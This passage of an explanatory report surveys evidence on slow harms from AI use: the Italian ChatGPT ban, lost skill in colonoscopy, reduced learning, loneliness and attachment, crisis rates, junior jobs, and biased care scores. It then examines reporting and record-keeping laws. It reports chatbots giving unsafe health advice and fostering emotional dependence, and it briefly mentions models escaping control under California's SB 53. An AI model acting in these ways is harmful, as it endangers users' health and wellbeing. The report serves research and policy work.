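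A ban in one country has a sharp start date, and neighbouring countries can show what would have happened without it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban to study the output of software developers on GitHub. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period.

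| Study | Developers | Compared with | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Other European countries | Days around the ban | Output halved for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | No overall change, more output from less experienced users |
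| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture software development, which goes through cycles of writing, testing and feedback. That is fair, but a longer period also gives unrelated events more time to affect Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper has stronger checks. They tested two false dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one in the spring of 2022, and found almost no effect on either. They also found that Italians rushed to use tools that hide their location, and rival chatbots remained available, so the ban reduced exposure without ending it.

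Only Italy lost ChatGPT, and anything else that happened there that month affected all the Italian developers together, so a larger sample would not average it out. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) partly avoided this problem by comparing Italian firms with one another. During the ban, the shares of firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms.

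The Italian ban lasted four weeks, so studies of it can detect only effects that appear within weeks and provide little evidence about depression or lost skills. A lasting age limit on companion chatbots would be more informative, especially if it took effect in different regions at different times. To tell whether the regions were already diverging, researchers would have to start measuring teenagers' mood in all of them at least a year before the first limit took effect.

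## Which slow AI harms have been measured so far?

Most studies of AI's effects on people have lasted weeks or months, so they can detect a harm that starts quickly but can't rule out a slow one. Researchers have had the most success measuring effects on skills and learning, because they can take the AI away and test what people can do without it.

### Colonoscopies without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found fewer adenomas when working without the software after it was introduced than they had before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians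 lose skills this way.

In the three months before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, about six in every 100 patients unknowingly went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before the software arrived.

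The study did not compare these centres with others that lacked the software, so the season, a different mix of patients or an existing downward trend could explain some or all of the fall. The study also included few colonoscopies per doctor, on average about 42 before and 34 after.

A Norwegian trial tested for the same loss and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a finding that a national registry records without waiting for laboratory results.

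| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the software was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian data therefore fit poorly with a loss as large as the central Polish estimate, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

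Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the exposure ends, as the breast cancer excess among the older American nurses seemed to. Even if it does, patients could still be at risk when a doctor who normally has the software is without it for a day. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their detection.

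The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and on average about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective Polish study, found better later performance among trainees who had learned with the software, but it included only six doctors.

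### Exams without the chatbot

Schools offer more data because pupils already take exams. The best-known experiment gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students one of three kinds of help during mathematics practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another had a version that gave hints and drew on teachers' input, and a third had only ordinary materials. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam, when nobody had AI. Students with the version that gave hints largely avoided this loss.

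Later trials have had mixed results. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students on a course in mathematical proof got an AI support system either early or later in the term. The early group scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A teacher who saw only the homework scores would have concluded that the system helped students learn.

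Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved students' test scores. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

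Students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay did not. But the students chose how to use AI, so the split is not random. The second group is also tiny, perhaps seven people, because about 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it and only 9% of those users delegated the writing.

Purpose-built AI tutors have done well over short periods. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American postgraduate entrance exam, and found equivalent gains from the two kinds of tutor. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI platform for GCSE science, which English pupils take at 16. Pupils who used the platform scored 0.33 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.48) higher than pupils who revised as usual. However, 31% of the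 pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than out of the AI group.

#### Ten years of mathematics homework

None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens when students use chatbots as they please for years. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, approached that question with records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that millions of American students use. They did not know who had used AI. They compared two kinds of problem instead:

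1. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot. Problems that require a student to read and manipulate a graph on the screen are not.
2. If students were not using AI, the time they spent on the two kinds should have followed similar trends before and after ChatGPT's release.
3. In the eleven quarters after the release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and there was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.
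4. In placement tests that students took under supervision, the gap in time did not appear.

The supervised tests also included some questions that the platform picked at random, which made it possible to check what students remembered. Students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (uncertainty range 2% to 44%). A fall of that size would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A researcher with only the unsupervised scores would have reported a large improvement in mathematics.

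The drop in supervised scores rests on 6,698 answers, a small fraction of the millions in the database, and its margin of error only just excludes no effect. Any other cause would need to have hurt word problems more than graph problems and to have begun around the end of 2022. A general decline in reading could have hurt word problems more, but there is no obvious reason for it to have begun then. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, though the result does not make homework on its platform look good.

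Differences in study time may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Contractor and Reyes held study time roughly constant, and students spent the minutes that AI saved them on reading, whereas ALEKS users could stop as soon as they had an answer. Time can't explain all of it, because the Turkish students learned less even though their practice sessions were scheduled. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that chatbots that give students answers can reduce what they learn, and that the quality of the work they submit with AI does not reveal the loss.

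Findings for adults at work are similarly mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on an unaided test. In another experiment, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not.

### Loneliness and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that used questionnaires to measure loneliness and emotional dependence in 981 ChatGPT users. The trial was far too small to detect new cases of depression. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments made a significant difference. Participants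 who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show whether four weeks of use was better or worse than none.

A better test of attachment came from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that told personal stories and sought friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which comes much closer to measuring dose than recording only whether someone uses a chatbot.

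In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Attachment grew, however. People felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and their sadness was 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions. The moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, so it did not simply rise with friendliness. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

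The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it was not necessarily a sign of illness. Kirk and colleagues measured feelings on scales and did not count people who had tried to cut down and failed. Their exposure data are more worrying. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became friendlier by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Half an hour with a chatbot would therefore have given a user a larger dose of friendliness in 2025 than in 2023.

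Studies of loneliness have given less consistent results. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

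Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and their results suggest that the true effect is much smaller than that. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the group that gave it up for a day, which is like moving the average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but its mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so if the effect is real, it comes less from simulated friends than from people asking AI what they would otherwise ask a colleague or a sister.

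Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, which could have biased their answers. The difference had grown to 0.16 two weeks after the experiment, but 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, and the reduction did not depend on how much time they spent using ChatGPT each day. A harm that builds up over years would show the same pattern. But account age was not randomised, and people who signed up early differ from those who signed up later in many ways.

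#### A year of follow-up

Two studies have followed users for about a year, and neither used random assignment. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in twelve months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also later used chatbots more, a selection effect that can make harmless chatbots look harmful. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

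The other study, *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart, and lost more than 60% of its participants. How heavily people used the service at the start had no direct association with their well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and felt worse. But that survey measured engagement, company and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot. The indirect associations were also very small, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

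Reddit posts let researchers follow people for longer, without enrolling them in a study. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, describes a comparison of Replika users with similar people over time. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, however, users often said they had turned to a companion after a bereavement or a break-up, and matching people on earlier posts can't fully correct for such events when they are recent.

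### Why 0.07% is not an effect

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis, applies these shares to 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with suicidal signs.

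These counts of users in distress are compatible with almost any effect of ChatGPT. Suppose the 560,000 is exactly right. If using ChatGPT raises the risk of such a crisis by a fifth, about 93,000 of these people would not have had one without it. If ChatGPT has no effect, it caused none of the crises. If it lowers the risk by a fifth, it prevents about 140,000 crises a week. OpenAI's figure would be 0.07% in all three cases. Distinguishing between them would require the rate among comparable non-users.

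The estimate of 560,000 is probably also inexact. OpenAI warns that detecting very rare events means accepting some false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the published figure. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also estimates that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. This estimate covers only the model's answers and doesn't show how many users recovered or got worse. Mengesha and colleagues relied on the same estimates in their exercise on self-harm, which classified the trend as improving.

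Other evidence comes from individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* collected 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Nearly a third mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. The median length of use, where reported, was 12 months. Lost sleep and compulsive use were common and may be clues to how such episodes develop. Respondents chose to take part, and the number of users they came from is unknown, so the survey can't show how common these harms are.

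*An Echo Chamber of One* does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis, because nobody has yet established that they do. The case reports are still worth taking seriously. W. E. Cooke had only one patient, and her tuberculosis complicated the diagnosis, but asbestos had scarred her lungs.

### Beginners on the payroll

Payroll records are the closest thing labour economists have to a disease registry, since they show every month who is employed, in what job and at what age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to young workers in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this relative decline.

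The comparison controls for changes that affect a whole firm, so a company that was shrinking in every department can't produce the result. It doesn't control for causes that affect only particular jobs within a firm. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All three would have cut the hiring of junior programmers even without ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline remained when they left out technology firms, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out.

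The study's weaker half is its measure of exposure, which comes from scores for occupations, including the GPT-4 score that rated court reporters at 0.96 and predicts actual use rather poorly. In a Danish study from the same year, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 occupations whether they used chatbots and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect and could rule out changes larger than about 1%. But they mostly observed people who already had jobs, while the feared harm is to applicants who never get one.

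Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub customers found less technical hiring at firms prompted to adopt an AI assistant. This result is consistent with the American payroll data and is stronger evidence of causation.

### Patients with the same score

Researchers measured one slow harm from an algorithm years before ChatGPT. American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. Using one hospital's scores and medical records, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted spending as a stand-in for need, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Parikh and colleagues note that programs that learn from past costs underestimate how ill Black patients are.

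Correcting the racial bias in the scores would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. No patient could have noticed the bias, because each saw at most the outcome of their own case. Doctors couldn't easily see it either, since a score that is slightly too low looks like any other score. The harm became obvious once somebody compared the scores with the diagnoses. The hospital already held both, just as the New York insulators' union held its membership rolls in 1948.

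Audits since then have mostly tested language models on invented patients. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Omar, Soffer and colleagues of over 1.7 million model outputs. The audit kept the medical facts the same and varied the patient's identity in 32 ways. Identity alone changed the models' recommendations on urgency, tests and referral.

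Confounding cannot explain such a result because nothing else differs between the invented patients, so it is stronger evidence of bias in the models than any hospital's records could provide. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a doctor may overrule the model and an audit of invented patients cannot show how many real patients got a later scan. The audit identifies a hazard, in the cancer agency's sense, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues measured how care was actually distributed.

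### Advice that leaves no record

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet asked ChatGPT about it, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and without access to the conversation they would "never be able to know with certainty" what it had told him. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case and argues that harm from AI health advice is largely invisible to the institutions meant to prevent it. A doctor's bad advice is noted in the patient's file and a dangerous drug leads to reports to the regulator, but a chatbot's bad advice leaves no record outside the company's servers, and its fluent wording gives the user no reason to complain. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about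 a lump may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis.

Bromide poisoning is at least rare enough for one case to stand out, which a late cancer diagnosis is not.

Some records do exist, because users can download their own ChatGPT history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to download and donate theirs. Among more than 200,000 conversations, they identified 15,555 about health. They used another company's language model to rate the safety of each answer, and it rated 21% to 26% of the conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. When they also gave the model what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. An earlier conversation might reveal an eating disorder, for example, which would make advice to fast dangerous even though it is harmless to most adults.

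The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. Part of this rise could be an artefact, because each conversation was scored by its worst answer. If people have longer conversations with newer models, there are more chances for one bad answer.

The study measures exposure to risky advice extremely well but has no data on outcomes, so nobody knows how many of these users took the wrong dose or stayed at home with a heart attack. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge this and interpret their scores as measures of risk rather than harm.

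### Grading the evidence

The table rates the best available evidence for each harm. "Good" in the first two columns means researchers knew who was exposed, or had a comparison group that differed in little else.

| Harm | Exposure measure | Comparison group | Follow-up | Replication | Most similar workplace case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost clinical skill | Good: software on or off | Fair: the same doctors earlier | Months | Conflicting: a loss in Poland, none in Norway | Night work and breast cancer, where the excess faded after nurses stopped |
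| Less learning | Good in trials, indirect on ALEKS | Good: random assignment | An hour to one term in trials, nearly three years on ALEKS | Partial: losses mainly where AI supplies answers | Asbestosis, which inspectors could measure by examining workers |
| Emotional dependence | Good: assigned versions of a chatbot | Good for attachment, none for diagnosed dependence | Four weeks | Poor: every study uses its own scale | Repetitive strain |
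| Loneliness | Fair: blocked in one trial, self-reported elsewhere | Good in one trial, weak elsewhere | Two weeks to a year | Conflicting, with small effects | Night work and heart disease, where ill health also changed exposure |
| Mental health crises | Poor: users only | None | None | None | The first case reports on asbestos |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Poor: scores for occupations | Fair: other jobs in the same firms | Nearly three years | Conflicting: a fall in America, no effect in Denmark | Hansen's study, which inferred night work from a woman's trade |
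| Biased allocation of care | Good: recorded scores | Good: patients with equal scores | About a year | Fair: later audits used invented patients | The New York insulators, whose records nobody had compared |
| Unsafe health advice | Good: real conversations | None | None | None for actual harm | Wartime shipyards, where the exposure was plain and the outcomes lay in the future |

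## Who must collect the data, and when is there enough to act?

AI companies have records of who used their products and for how long, while hospitals and health ministries have records of who fell ill. A study of slow statistical harm needs both, but very few laws require anyone to combine them. Workplace law has had longer to deal with the same problem.

### Thirty years of records

American law accounts for the delay between exposure and harm by making employers keep records for decades. A 1980 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires them to keep exposure records for at least 30 years and medical records for the length of the job plus 30 years. Employers must normally give workers, former workers and, with some limits, their unions free access to these records within 15 working days. The rule covers repetitive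 motion as well as dust and chemicals.

Employers must also keep any finished statistical study that draws on individual workers' exposure or medical records for 30 years, and show it to workers who ask. Such a rule would have made it much harder for an asbestos company to know about deaths without its workers finding out.

The rule requires employers to keep whatever records exist but not to measure anything, although separate standards for asbestos and some other hazards do require measurement. If a firm closes with no successor, it must tell its current workers about their rights three months beforehand, but the records may then be lost.

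Most American employers with more than ten workers must also keep their injury logs for five years and give a copy to any worker who asks by the end of the next business day. But an illness enters the log only if somebody decides that work played a part. If a common illness were 20% more frequent in a factory, the employer would almost always decide that work had played no part in a given case, and the log would not show the increase. An exposure record is a better model for AI because it requires no such decision, and epidemiologists can use it decades later to find out what happened to the people it names.

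In Germany, employers must join and finance public accident insurers, which pay for follow-up. When an asbestos worker leaves a job, the employer can, with the worker's consent, transfer responsibility for later check-ups to the insurer. The check-ups then continue even if the employer goes bankrupt. Baur puts the cost of recognised asbestos disease at more than €500 million a year, over 80% of it for pensions.

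The insurers also decide which claims to accept, so they have a financial reason to reject doubtful ones. Baur, a severe critic of the system, thinks asbestosis and lung cancer in particular are under-reported, largely because assessors rely too much on counts of fibres in the lung. An AI fund that both looked for harm and paid compensation for it would have the same conflict of interest.

### Would anyone have to report 4,000 extra cases?

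The most extensive AI law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A simple way to test it and its American counterparts is to consider a million users among whom a common illness becomes 20% more frequent, rising from 20,000 cases a year to 24,000.

Article 73 of the Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts chronic disease, and psychological disease that interferes with daily life, as serious harms to health, so the illness in the example could qualify.

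The 4,000 cases would still fail for three reasons:

1. High-risk systems are mainly those used in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, or as safety components of products. An ordinary companion chatbot is probably not one.
2. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A chatbot that makes people dependent while working exactly as its designers intended has not obviously deviated from anything.
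3. The draft treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or more probably would not have. For each of the 24,000 patients, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is one in six.

The third reason is the least necessary. A company with good evidence of 4,000 extra cases would be practically certain that its product had harmed people, even though it couldn't identify any of them. The Commission could settle this by adding to its guidance that a reliably measured excess in a group counts as harm to persons.

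The draft already applies this reasoning to discrimination. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are large in scale, and one of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were might therefore be reportable if somebody compared its scores with the diagnoses, but a program that made patients of every background slightly sicker probably would not be.

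The 15-day limit also starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. That suits a crash, but a company that never looks for slow harms has nothing to report.

The European Commission's *Article 72* is more promising, because it requires suppliers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The purpose is to check that the systems still comply with the Act, whose requirements include managing risks to health. A conscientious supplier could take that to include comparing outcomes in people exposed and not exposed to its product, but a less conscientious one could monitor only error rates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a method of analysis.

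The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. Adding three lines to it would help a great deal: how many people the system affected, what happened to them, and what happened to similar people it did not affect.

Article 55 requires makers of the largest general-purpose models, those the Act regards as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives a 15-day limit for reporting serious harm to mental or physical health and notes that companies may group similar incidents in one report. Grouping helps only with cases that somebody has already linked.

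#### Which rules apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Office appears to be active. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were not ready in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery or toys.

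The amendment did not change the start date of Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them do not apply yet. In practice, Articles 72 and 73 probably bind nobody until the end of 2027.

Some exposure will go unmonitored even then. According to the law firm Cooley, systems lawfully on the market before the new dates are exempt from the additional obligations unless their design changes significantly, though suppliers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits agency that bought a biased program this year could make decisions with it for four years before the monitoring rules applied.

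The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and that involve something like help with a weapon or a model escaping control. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

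| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Would the 4,000 cases be reported? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | In practice, from December 2027 | No, but monitoring might find them |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, from December 2027 | No, on the draft guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force and enforceable | Only if the company had found them, and perhaps not then |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No |
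| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | No |

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also list China and South Korea among the places with reporting duties. The Chinese rule they describe requires companies to report illegal content and to let users report problems, but neither requirement covers a raised rate of illness.

The Act's record-keeping rules are also poorly suited to harms that take years to appear. Once the high-risk rules apply, companies must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, while American employers must keep dust measurements for at least 30 years.

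### Who gets to see the usage data?

Regulators know much less than the companies they regulate. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), blame this on a lack of in-house experts, poor access to companies' systems and trade secrecy. They note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

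Companies could study their own products, and some do. But a company that finds nothing will struggle to be believed, and one that finds harm has a reason to delay publication. Turner & Newall got Doll and Peto to agree not to publish without its approval. An AI company doesn't need such an agreement with its own staff, because it can already decide whether they can publish their work.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a way round this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a company's internal data, under detailed rules that have applied since October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include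 serious harm to mental and physical health.

This law is a useful start for studying chatbots, but it has two large gaps. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot, or some part of it such as its web search, as a very large platform or search engine. A companion app with two million devoted users is too small to qualify, although its users may face a higher risk than people who ask a general chatbot for recipes. The law also gives researchers access only to the platform's data, and they still need health records and a comparison group of people who don't use the product.

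An exposure registry would fill more of the gap. Companies would deposit the same monthly summaries of use that a statistics office would need for linking use to health records, and would add the time of day and model version.

A list of who talks to a simulated partner at night is sensitive even if it contains no messages. The usual remedy is consent, but people who consent differ from those who refuse, as Character.AI users who donated their logs differed from those who didn't. The Digital Services Act does not necessarily require each user's consent, which reduces that bias but makes strict control of the data more important. A body that neither regulates nor sells AI should hold the registry. Wei and Heim describe a precedent in aviation, where pilots and others report near-accidents to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity.

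Storing the data would cost little. If a monthly entry takes 30 bytes, 30 years of entries come to about 11 kilobytes per person, and a billion people's entries would fit on one large hard drive. Security, staff and links to health records would cost far more, though probably still little by the AI industry's standards.

AI companies may want to keep usage figures by product and month from competitors. National statistics offices already hold firms' confidential sales figures. American workplace law lets an employer withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but the employer must reveal it to a doctor treating a poisoned worker in an emergency. In other cases, the employer must reveal it to health professionals who need it and agree to keep it confidential. An AI company could likewise keep its model's design private and still tell researchers which version each user had and when.

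Anyone with a billion records and a hundred possible outcomes will find misleading associations by chance, and newspapers will print them. Companies should follow the same rule as researchers, who are expected to choose their analyses in advance and publish them all. The American requirement that employers show workers finished analyses could also be extended to AI companies and their users, so that users could see a company's internal study of chatbots and sleep, for example.

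Gailmard and colleagues raise a different worry, that broad duties to report will discourage companies or bury regulators in poor data. They recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for the rest. That is sensible for events, but a 20% rise in a common illness would fit neither category, because nobody would notice an event to report. A monthly file of usage avoids this problem because no one has to decide what counts as harm, and the file is the same size whether or not the product is safe.

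### How much evidence is enough?

The argument for acting early is strongest when latency is long. Suppose a million people start using a product each year, 4,000 of each year's group eventually fall ill because of it, and the illness takes ten years to appear. If researchers need five more years to establish the cause, 15 groups will have been exposed, and about 60,000 people will already be ill or due to fall ill. New rules will protect only those who start later. If the harm fades when exposure stops, as the breast cancer excess among the older nurses may have done, delay matters much less.

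Delay can also leave researchers without a comparison group, because once every hospital uses detection software and trains its doctors with it, no doctors will be unexposed. Asbestos and night work never reached everyone, but AI may come close.

Most weak signals, however, are wrong. Suppose researchers investigate 100 suspected AI harms, ten of which are real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm for each of the other 90.

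| Chance of detecting a real harm | Real harms found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 20% | 2 | 4.5 | 31% |

Small studies belong in the second row. If a second team with good data repeated the study behind every alarm in the first row, about 6.4 real harms and 0.2 false alarms would remain. Replication is therefore worth waiting for when a restriction is expensive, although it cannot remove a bias that both studies share.

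Restrictions can also do harm. Some lonely people may lose the only conversation they have all day. Others will move to an unregulated service, much as Italians rushed to hide their location when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. An early rule may also stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date, as the tentative American dust limit of 1938 did.

Hill argued that the amount of proof required before acting should depend on the consequences of acting on a false suspicion and of ignoring a true one. Suppose a chatbot is suspected of causing 4,000 extra cases of depression a year among a million users, and that preventing one case is worth $20,000.

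1. A night-time limit would prevent half of the cases, worth $40 million. It would cost users $5 each in inconvenience, or $5 million in all. The limit is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a one in eight chance of being true.
2. A ban would prevent all the cases, worth $80 million, but users would lose benefits worth $200 each, or $200 million. The ban isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain.
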